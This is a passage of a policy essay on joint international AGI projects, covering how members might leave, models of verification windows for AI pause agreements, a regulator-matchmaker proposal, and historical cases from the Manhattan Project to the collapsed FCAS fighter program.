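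Under Belfield's gradual plan, the allies would agree on a pilot, build a cluster and train one model, then pay for a larger cluster if the first worked. Private and national programs would join later, mainly because the project would get the best chips first. A new stage would start every one or two years, so there would be time for only two or three if AGI were three years away. A partner that planned to cheat could also behave well while the stakes were small and wait for a large contribution before cheating.

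Handing over most resources at the start, as in Leicht's plan for a breakaway group, would bind members to the project sooner, but they would have to trust one another more, and with less evidence.

The members could also agree on what happens to a leaver's chips. Under MIRI's proposed halt, a state that withdraws must spend 12 months helping to neutralize its chip clusters and other assets it could use to build superintelligence. A state that left to race would presumably ignore this rule unless the others could enforce it.

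### How long the others have to respond

A leaver's odds also depend on how quickly its former partners react. Their response window is the time between detecting a solo program and that program becoming decisive. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) calculates a similar window for two rival countries, one six months ahead of the other, that agree to pause AI development for 36 months. Gan asks how long the follower would need to catch up if it secretly resumed work while the leader stayed paused. This window opens when the secret work begins, so it includes the time the leader takes to detect it.

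The follower's capability, F_B, grows at this rate:

dF_B/dt = a_B × e^(γt) × φ(F_B)/φ(0) + δ(F − F_B)

Here F is the leader's capability, on a scale from 0, where AI automates machine learning engineering, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. The first term is the follower's own research, which starts at a speed of about a_B and accelerates as computing power grows (γ) and as better AI helps with the research (φ). The second term is diffusion, which closes a fixed fraction δ of the gap each month (10.6 percent in Gan's example) and stops if the follower takes the lead.

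Diffusion supplies 81 percent of the follower's progress at first, but it shrinks as the gap closes, so the follower slows down as it approaches the paused leader and needs 12 months to make up a six-month lag. If it had as much computing power as the leader and relied entirely on its own research, it would need only 4.4 months.

Computing power doubles every six months in the model, even during the pause, so a program that starts later catches up faster. Catching up takes 8.6 months after a 12-month pause and 5.7 months after a 24-month pause, although the leader's visible lead hasn't changed. Inspectors who take ten months to detect cheating would be fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later.

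Gan then works out how short the window can get before the agreement fails. Each country gets 2.5 if both comply and 1 if both race. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if its rival doesn't respond in time, and 1 if the rival catches it and resumes its own program. If z is the chance of getting caught in time, the expected payoff from cheating is 3.2 − 2.2z, so complying is better once z exceeds about 32 percent.

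Neither country will pay more for monitoring than the 1.5 it gains from cooperation. At the assumed price, spending 1.5 buys enough monitoring to detect a secret program after 18 months on average. The chance of detecting it within w months is then 1 − e^(−w/18), which reaches 32 percent at the critical window of 6.89 months. If the follower can catch up in less time, deterring it costs more than cooperation is worth.

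| Version of the agreement | Last month in which cooperation is possible |
|---|---|
| Basic example | 18.9 |
| Responding takes two months after detection | 10.9 |
| Both countries verifiably do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never possible |

Shared safety research makes compliance safer and therefore more valuable. In the version with cheaper monitoring, month 31.8 is instead the point after which the calculation no longer applies, because so little of the pause remains that the leader would restart before a cheater could catch up.

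These dates come from an illustrative calibration of a pause between two rivals, and Gan says some of its values are not based on evidence. The dates also depend on how dangerous a race is. In the scenario behind the calibration, a race has an 80 percent chance of catastrophe. If governments believed that figure, the leader would at first prefer to keep waiting even if its rival cheated, so its threat to restart would not deter cheating. Cooperation would then be possible only from month 6.1, when safety research had made a race less deadly, to month 10.4.

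Unlike the paused leader, the remaining members of a joint project would still be working when someone left, so they wouldn't have to decide whether to restart. In the model, a follower can't overtake a leader that advances at least as fast as the follower's own research. A project that kept most of the computing power might therefore never fall behind.

But members of a joint project start out even, so they lack the six-month lead that protects Gan's leader. For evenly matched rivals, Gan measures the window by how long a secret program needs to build a decisive lead over a paused rival. In the basic example, cooperation is never possible if a lead of six months' normal progress is decisive, but it lasts until month 12.4 if a decisive lead takes 12 months' progress.

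Pooling chips can make up for some of this. Under the model's progress equation, a secret program that starts with all of its country's computing power makes six months' progress in six months. With a quarter of that power, the same progress takes 10.4 months, which is longer than the critical window.

A joint project would face the same shrinking window, though not on the same dates. As the computing power outside the project grew, members would need to detect a solo program faster, even if nobody seemed to be pulling ahead. A shared data center would help by making monitoring somewhat easier, because colleagues there see one another's work.

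### A matchmaker for rival developers

Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, proposes a looser kind of pooling. A regulator would pair AI developers whose chips, data and methods complement each other, and the two would share some of these but stay separate. The regulator would charge a fee for each deal and spend it on alignment research. The fee is a Pigouvian tax, which charges people for the harm they do to others. Sharing speeds up both developers and leaves less time for safety research, so the fee should equal the expected harm this adds.

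The proposal builds on Tan's model, in which players deploy AGI even when they expect to lose from doing so. Kapelko proves that the fund would eventually make AI safe enough to end this situation, if the deals continued and the research did little to advance capabilities.

Suppose two developers are worth 100 each and sharing would add 20 to their combined value. If the regulator charges them a total fee of 8 to match them, each gains 6. Without the regulator, they would spend 12 on finding a suitable exchange, drawing up a contract and checking compliance. Each would then gain only 4, so they use the regulator as their matchmaker.

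Kapelko assumes that the fee will be lower than the cost of a private deal, but it may not be. If sharing added 15 in expected harm, a correct fee would be 15, and the developers would make a private deal instead and pay nothing for the harm. This becomes more likely as the technology becomes more dangerous.

The penalty for avoiding the fee is exclusion from later deals. In the example, each developer saves 4 by going around the regulator but gives up a gain of 6 on every future deal. The threat of exclusion deters developers only if each deal has more than a 40 percent chance of leading to another. Kapelko expects a handful of developers to deal with one another repeatedly, which is plausible while AGI is distant. Close to AGI, a developer might expect the next deal to be the last, in which case the threat would not deter it.

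The model also counts what a developer gains from a deal but leaves out how the deal changes its chance of beating its partner. Suppose a leader worth 100 and a follower worth 50 gain 7.5 each. If these values measure their resources and m is 1, the leader's chance of winning falls from 0.67 to 0.65. In a winner-take-all race, the leader might refuse a deal that gives both developers more resources.

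Alignment research can also improve capabilities. Kapelko shows that if too much of the funded work does so, the fund can't win its race against capabilities by making more deals. Governments could also bypass the regulator, and export controls would block many deals across borders.

Even if all the assumptions held, the matchmaker would leave every solo program in place, because each developer would get something it lacked and keep everything it needed to continue alone.

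### One target and one point of control

Pooling so much in one project gives attackers a single target and could give a few people control of the most powerful AI. Spreading out the data centers limits what one attack can destroy, but gives the project more sites and staff to protect. With split custody, a thief would need six of the nine pieces to read the weights, but a saboteur could make them unreadable by destroying four. The founders would therefore need backups, which thieves could also target.

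On control, Belfield replies that frontier training already costs so much that only four or five giant companies and their partners can compete, so a joint project would reduce the number of programs from perhaps four to one. That would still be a large change, leaving developers less freedom to try different approaches and exposing every member to any flaw in the project's method. Forethought thinks a coalition is less likely than a single country to become a dictatorship, because each member will demand protection from the others. Its draft treaty would also let members prohibit an AI that is loyal to one country or person. But Forethought counts the concentration of power among its main reservations about a joint project.

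Kill switches divide control among the founders, but if any founder could use them alone, a member could shut down its partners' data centers as it left. A founder might also use them by mistake, in a panic or as blackmail. Suppose each of the nine has a 2 percent chance of doing so in a given year. If one founder is enough to shut down the project, the chance of a shutdown that year is 17 percent. If it takes two, and they act independently, the chance falls to about 1 percent. Requiring two would also prevent a founder that left alone from disabling its partners' data centers, while any two of the eight left behind could still disable the chips it had seized.

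## Past joint projects whose members could go alone

Governments have left joint technology projects or shut one another out of them. Four cases, from the atomic bomb to a fighter program that collapsed in June 2026, show how states behaved when at least one member could continue alone.

### Britain and the Manhattan Project

In September 1941, Britain became the first state to decide to build an atomic bomb. According to Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*, the British showed no enthusiasm when President Roosevelt proposed a joint project, because they thought they were ahead. A year later, they lacked the steel and skilled workers for even a pilot plant to separate uranium, while the American program had grown into the Manhattan Project. The minister in charge warned that Britain's early research was "a dwindling asset".

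Britain therefore joined on American terms. Under the Quebec Agreement of August 1943, scientists working on the same part of the project would share everything, but the two governments would settle case by case what to share about large plants. The American president would decide what commercial benefits Britain got after the war. The British Academy counts 19 British scientists in the team sent to Los Alamos, where the project designed the bomb. No British staff entered the American plants that produced plutonium.

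The promises to continue after the war were weak. Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in 1944 to collaborate until both chose to stop, but Roosevelt never told his own government. In November 1945, President Truman signed a statement calling for "full and effective cooperation". When Prime Minister Attlee then asked for help building plants, Truman replied that the phrase covered only basic science, according to Arneson's State Department memorandum, *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*. In August 1946, the McMahon Act banned Americans from sharing nuclear information even with close allies, so the United States, the stronger member, had in effect left the project and kept its plants.

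Britain decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb. *What's the Context?* (2022), by British government historians, says that ministers knew the country could not afford it, and that those in charge of spending were not at the meeting. Britain tested its bomb in October 1952, five years and nine months later. The design closely followed the American plutonium bomb that British scientists had helped develop. The reactors gave more trouble, because errors in the design calculations meant they produced less plutonium than planned, barely enough for the test. Excluding Britain from part of the joint work seems to have slowed its solo program but did not stop it.

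Britain also had uranium the Americans needed. From 1946, the two countries split new ore equally, and Britain built up far more than it could use while the American program ran short. The United States reopened talks in November 1947, largely to get that ore. Under the deal of January 1948, it got most of the uranium, and Britain got information in nine agreed areas. Brown notes that the United States had then achieved its aims, and Britain had less to offer when it pressed for complete collaboration in 1949. The United States offered to supply Britain with bombs if it stopped making its own, but Britain refused. The exposure of Klaus Fuchs, a British scientist who had spied for the Soviet Union, ended the talks in 1950.

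Britain and the United States resumed full cooperation only in 1958, after Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb and the Soviet Sputnik satellites had alarmed Washington. Britain's solo program never overtook the American one, but it probably helped Britain get better terms.

### Symphonie and the American launchers

Intelsat, the model for Forethought's AGI project, had a similar dispute in the 1970s. The United States held a majority of the consortium at first, an American company managed it, and American firms built most of its satellites. In 1967, France and West Germany agreed to build a communications satellite of their own, Symphonie.

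Intelsat had shown that communications satellites could make money, but it had not given Europeans a way to launch them. France and Germany planned to use Europa, a rocket that several European countries were developing together, but it failed repeatedly. The two countries turned to the United States, which agreed to launch their Symphonie satellites only if they used them for experiments and did not compete commercially with Intelsat. They accepted, and American rockets launched the two satellites in 1974 and 1975.

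So France and Germany could build a satellite on their own but could not operate it commercially. The restriction strengthened the French case for a European launcher, which France had wanted anyway. In July 1973, before Symphonie had flown, European governments agreed to develop Ariane. It first flew in December 1979, and in 1983 it launched a satellite for Intelsat.

France and Germany never left Intelsat. New agreements that took effect in 1973 reduced the American company's control of it, though members still had to consult Intelsat before setting up rival international systems. The American condition protected Intelsat's business for a few years, but it led the United States to lose its near-monopoly on launching Western satellites.

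### France and the Rafale

France's departure from the European fighter program in 1985 was closer to what the exit condition describes. The air forces of Britain, France, West Germany, Italy and Spain had begun planning a common fighter in 1983. The French company Dassault was already developing a national fighter, which became the Rafale, and had sold about 1,500 Mirage fighters abroad. British companies were building an experimental fighter, but Britain's defense secretary, Michael Heseltine, wanted a joint aircraft and argued that a national one would cost 15 to 20 percent more.

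*Eurofighter Typhoon* (Ritchie, 2025), an official history for the Royal Air Force, describes two years of argument between France and its partners. France wanted a lighter aircraft that could attack ground targets and fly from aircraft carriers, with a smaller French engine. Its partners mainly wanted an aircraft for air combat. At one point the proposed weights differed by only a quarter of a tonne. France also wanted the design office in Paris and a French technical director, which Heseltine considered French domination.

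Dassault learned little from the joint project because it refused to exchange technical information until the governments had committed to a project that it would lead. But the talks gave it time. In March 1985, the British ambassador in Paris warned that France was using them to advance its own design, and that every delay to the joint fighter helped Dassault sell more Mirages. In July, Dassault asked for another six to nine months to check the other companies' data, but said it could start on its own design at once.

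Chancellor Helmut Kohl badly wanted France in the project, so the partners kept offering compromises. At a meeting in Turin that began on August 1, Britain, West Germany and Italy signed an agreement without France. Spain joined them in September. The British embassy reported that the French seemed "slightly stunned", perhaps because they had expected Germany to wait for them.

The Rafale cost France far more than it had expected, and it spent several years looking for partners without finding any. IRIS, a French think tank, compares the costs of several fighters:

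| Fighter | Program cost (€ billion) | Aircraft | Cost per aircraft (€ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rafale | More than 50 | 178 | About 280 |
| Eurofighter | More than 90 | Nearly 500 | About 180 |
| American F-22 | 62 | 195 | About 320 |
| A new French-only fighter | Close to 100 | About 100 | About 1,000 |

By these figures, a Rafale costs over 50 percent more than a Eurofighter, a much bigger gap than Heseltine predicted. The aircraft differ, so going alone doesn't explain the whole gap, but France had to spread its development costs over fewer aircraft. Exports eventually helped. Dassault Aviation's *2025 Annual Report* lists orders for 533 Rafales, 323 of them from abroad.

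The remaining partners stayed together but argued about the aircraft's weight, engine and radar, with Germany wanting to cut costs and Britain wanting performance. The Eurofighter entered service in 2003, years later than planned. Even so, Ritchie thinks the project probably benefited from France's departure, because five governments would have found it even harder to agree. He adds that losing a leading member later would have done far more damage. France left before the partners had finished defining the aircraft, so they had little work to redo.

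### The end of the joint FCAS fighter

France and Germany tried again in 2017 with the Future Combat Air System (FCAS), a fighter linked to drones and sensors, and Spain joined later. Brussels Signal (2026) puts the estimated cost at around €100 billion. Dassault again demanded to lead work on the aircraft, and Airbus, which represented Germany and Spain, resisted. The companies also fought over how to divide the work and the intellectual property.

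France could make the most credible threat to leave. Ifri, a French research institute, reported in 2025 that officials in Berlin thought Dassault was "in a position of strength". Dassault had kept its ability to design a whole fighter by building the Rafale. German companies had shared the work on the Eurofighter with foreign partners, which probably made a solo German fighter harder. Even so, both sides talked about going alone. A deputy in the Assemblée nationale, the French parliament's lower house, asked why France, which had set aside €1.6 billion for the project for 2023–26, should keep paying for it while it was paralyzed.

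In June 2026, Chancellor Friedrich Merz told President Emmanuel Macron that the companies could not agree, and the two governments gave up the joint fighter. They said they would continue with the "combat cloud", the data links between aircraft and drones. The quarrel also spread to another joint project, a European drone. Dassault accused Airbus of trying to exclude it from that project.

Neither side has gone alone so far. Eric Trappier, Dassault's chief executive, told the French Senate that his company and its French partners had the technology for a new fighter, but that France might not have the money. Loeve and Hepher report in *France's Dassault open to cooperation after fighter programme collapse* that Trappier was open to partners outside Europe and described an upgraded "Super Rafale" as the fallback. If IRIS is right, a new French fighter would cost about as much as the estimate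 for the whole of FCAS.

On the German side, Airbus and seven other companies formed an alliance called "Team Gen 6" within days and asked the government for contracts by the second half of the year, according to AFP's *Firms to sign partnership for new fighter jet in Berlin Thursday*. Their existing FCAS contracts were due to end in 2026 (Sprenger, 2026, *German, Spanish FCAS companies rally to preserve breakthrough fighter tech*). Spanish companies formed a similar group.

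Germany still had no new partner at the end of November. In October, *Schweden oder Briten* (Linnemann, 2026) said a defense ministry paper reportedly recommended building a fighter with Sweden and Spain instead of Britain. *German Airbus Workers and Lawmakers Push Back Against Joining GCAP* (Satam, 2026) reported that Airbus employee representatives and a German lawmaker warned that Germany would have a subordinate role if it joined GCAP, the joint program of Britain, Italy and Japan. Defense Minister Boris Pistorius expects a decision by the end of March 2027, the aviation site aero.de reported in *Pistorius* (2026).

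### Control, dependence and exclusion

The strongest member caused much of the trouble in all four cases, but it didn't always leave. France had the best solo option in both fighter projects and used it to demand control. The United States already controlled the bomb project and largely controlled Intelsat, and it used that control to limit what its partners could do. Members of a joint AGI project therefore have to worry about a strong member staying and shutting the others out, as well as about one leaving.

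Governments also cared about control, not just their share of the work or the profits. Britain built a bomb it could not afford, partly because ministers did not want to depend on an American monopoly. These cases suggest that S, the value of a member's share in the exit condition, can be much lower for a government than the share's size implies if the share comes without control.

A joint project can keep its strongest member by letting it lead. In 1983, a British official pointed out that France had stayed in the Anglo-French Jaguar program, where it led the design, but had left the British-led Tornado program. But American dominance of Intelsat was one reason the Europeans wanted their own satellites. Forethought's plan to give the United States 52 percent of the equity could likewise make the United States more willing to stay and some of the other founders more willing to leave.

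Dependence on a partner delayed solo programs but didn't prevent them. Britain took almost six years to replace what the United States had withheld, and Ariane first flew a little over six years after Europe approved it. If a state cut off from advanced chips also needed about six years to replace them, and AGI were three years away, the cutoff would last long enough to decide the race. Over a decade or more, the cutoff might instead create a second supplier.

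Exclusion helped create a new competitor in both cases, but it doesn't always. Canada also took part in the wartime bomb project and lost access under the McMahon Act, but it never built a bomb. An excluded state seems more likely to become a rival when it has both the means to go alone and a strong wish for independence.

### Why AGI could turn out differently

None of these prizes went to a single winner. The Rafale and the Eurofighter both entered service and found foreign buyers. The American monopoly on the bomb came closest to a decisive advantage, but it lasted only four years, partly because of Soviet espionage. Britain still thought it worthwhile to become the third country with the bomb.

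This matters because the odds of winning hardly affect the decision when there is room for several winners. If W equals L and there is no risk of catastrophe, the exit condition becomes:

W − c > S

France had to decide whether its own fighter, net of its cost, was worth more to it than a share in a joint one. The chance of arriving first, p, played no part in that decision. The fighter cases are therefore useful evidence about cost and control, but they provide almost none about how a government would behave if the loser might lose everything.

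The members were also mostly allies. Germany did not fear that France would use the Rafale to conquer it, so the fear of being left behind was much weaker than it might be in a race to AGI. If they feared this more, partners in an AGI project might leave sooner or try harder to stop another member from leaving.

Danger to the other members played little part either. A badly designed fighter mainly threatens its own pilots and the people below. Nuclear weapons endanger everyone, but mainly through war, not through the first state to build one losing control of it. The closest example of exclusion making a project less safe is the 1957 fire at Britain's Windscale plutonium works. Britain had considered cooling its reactors with helium, but the United States would not supply it for weapons work, so Britain used air. Helium, unlike air, can't feed a fire, though a helium-cooled reactor could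 have failed in other ways. These cases can't show whether the risk of a shared catastrophe would have made the members more willing to stay.

Four chosen cases also cannot show how often members leave. They were chosen because a member could go alone and there was a dispute about it, so they make exit look more common than it is. Even in a random sample of four projects, all four would lose a member about one time in twenty if the true exit rate were 47 percent. In other projects, members stayed even though they wanted to leave. In 1964, a new British government wanted to leave Concorde, the supersonic airliner it was developing with France. The treaty had no withdrawal clause, and Britain stayed after its lawyers warned that France could sue for damages.
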